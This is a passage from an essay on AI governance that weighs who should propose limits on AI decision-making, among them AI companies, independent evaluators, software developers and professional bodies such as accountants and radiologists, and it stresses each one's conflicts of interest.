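AI companies know the systems best and have the most to gain from permissive limits on what AI may decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz calls even the safety standards that Anthropic presents as exemplary "woefully inadequate".

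Independent evaluators have less to gain from sales. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei compares this kind of monitoring to bank supervision, but Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who needs a company's consent for access also has a reason not to offend it. Mandatory access would remove that conflict but create a smaller one, because evaluators would benefit from rules that required more evaluation.

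Software developers have a lot of practical experience supervising agents. But they have no professional college that can set binding standards for them, and those who work at AI companies would be judging their employers' products.

For particular uses, the occupations that already do the work are probably best placed to propose limits on what AI may decide. Accountants know how payments go wrong and what a false invoice looks like, so an accountancy body could propose sensible limits for AI agents that make payments. But it might also propose that a qualified accountant approve every payment, which would protect its members' income at least as much as it would prevent losses. Suppliers would bear some of the cost of mistakes but would have no seat on such a body.

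A professional body can give sound advice even when it has a conflict of interest. The American radiology societies had their members' work at stake when they objected to autonomous software in 2020, but some of their objections were sound, and the FDA had the authority to decide. An accountancy body could likewise advise on AI agents that make payments, if a regulator that earned nothing from extra checks could reject its advice.
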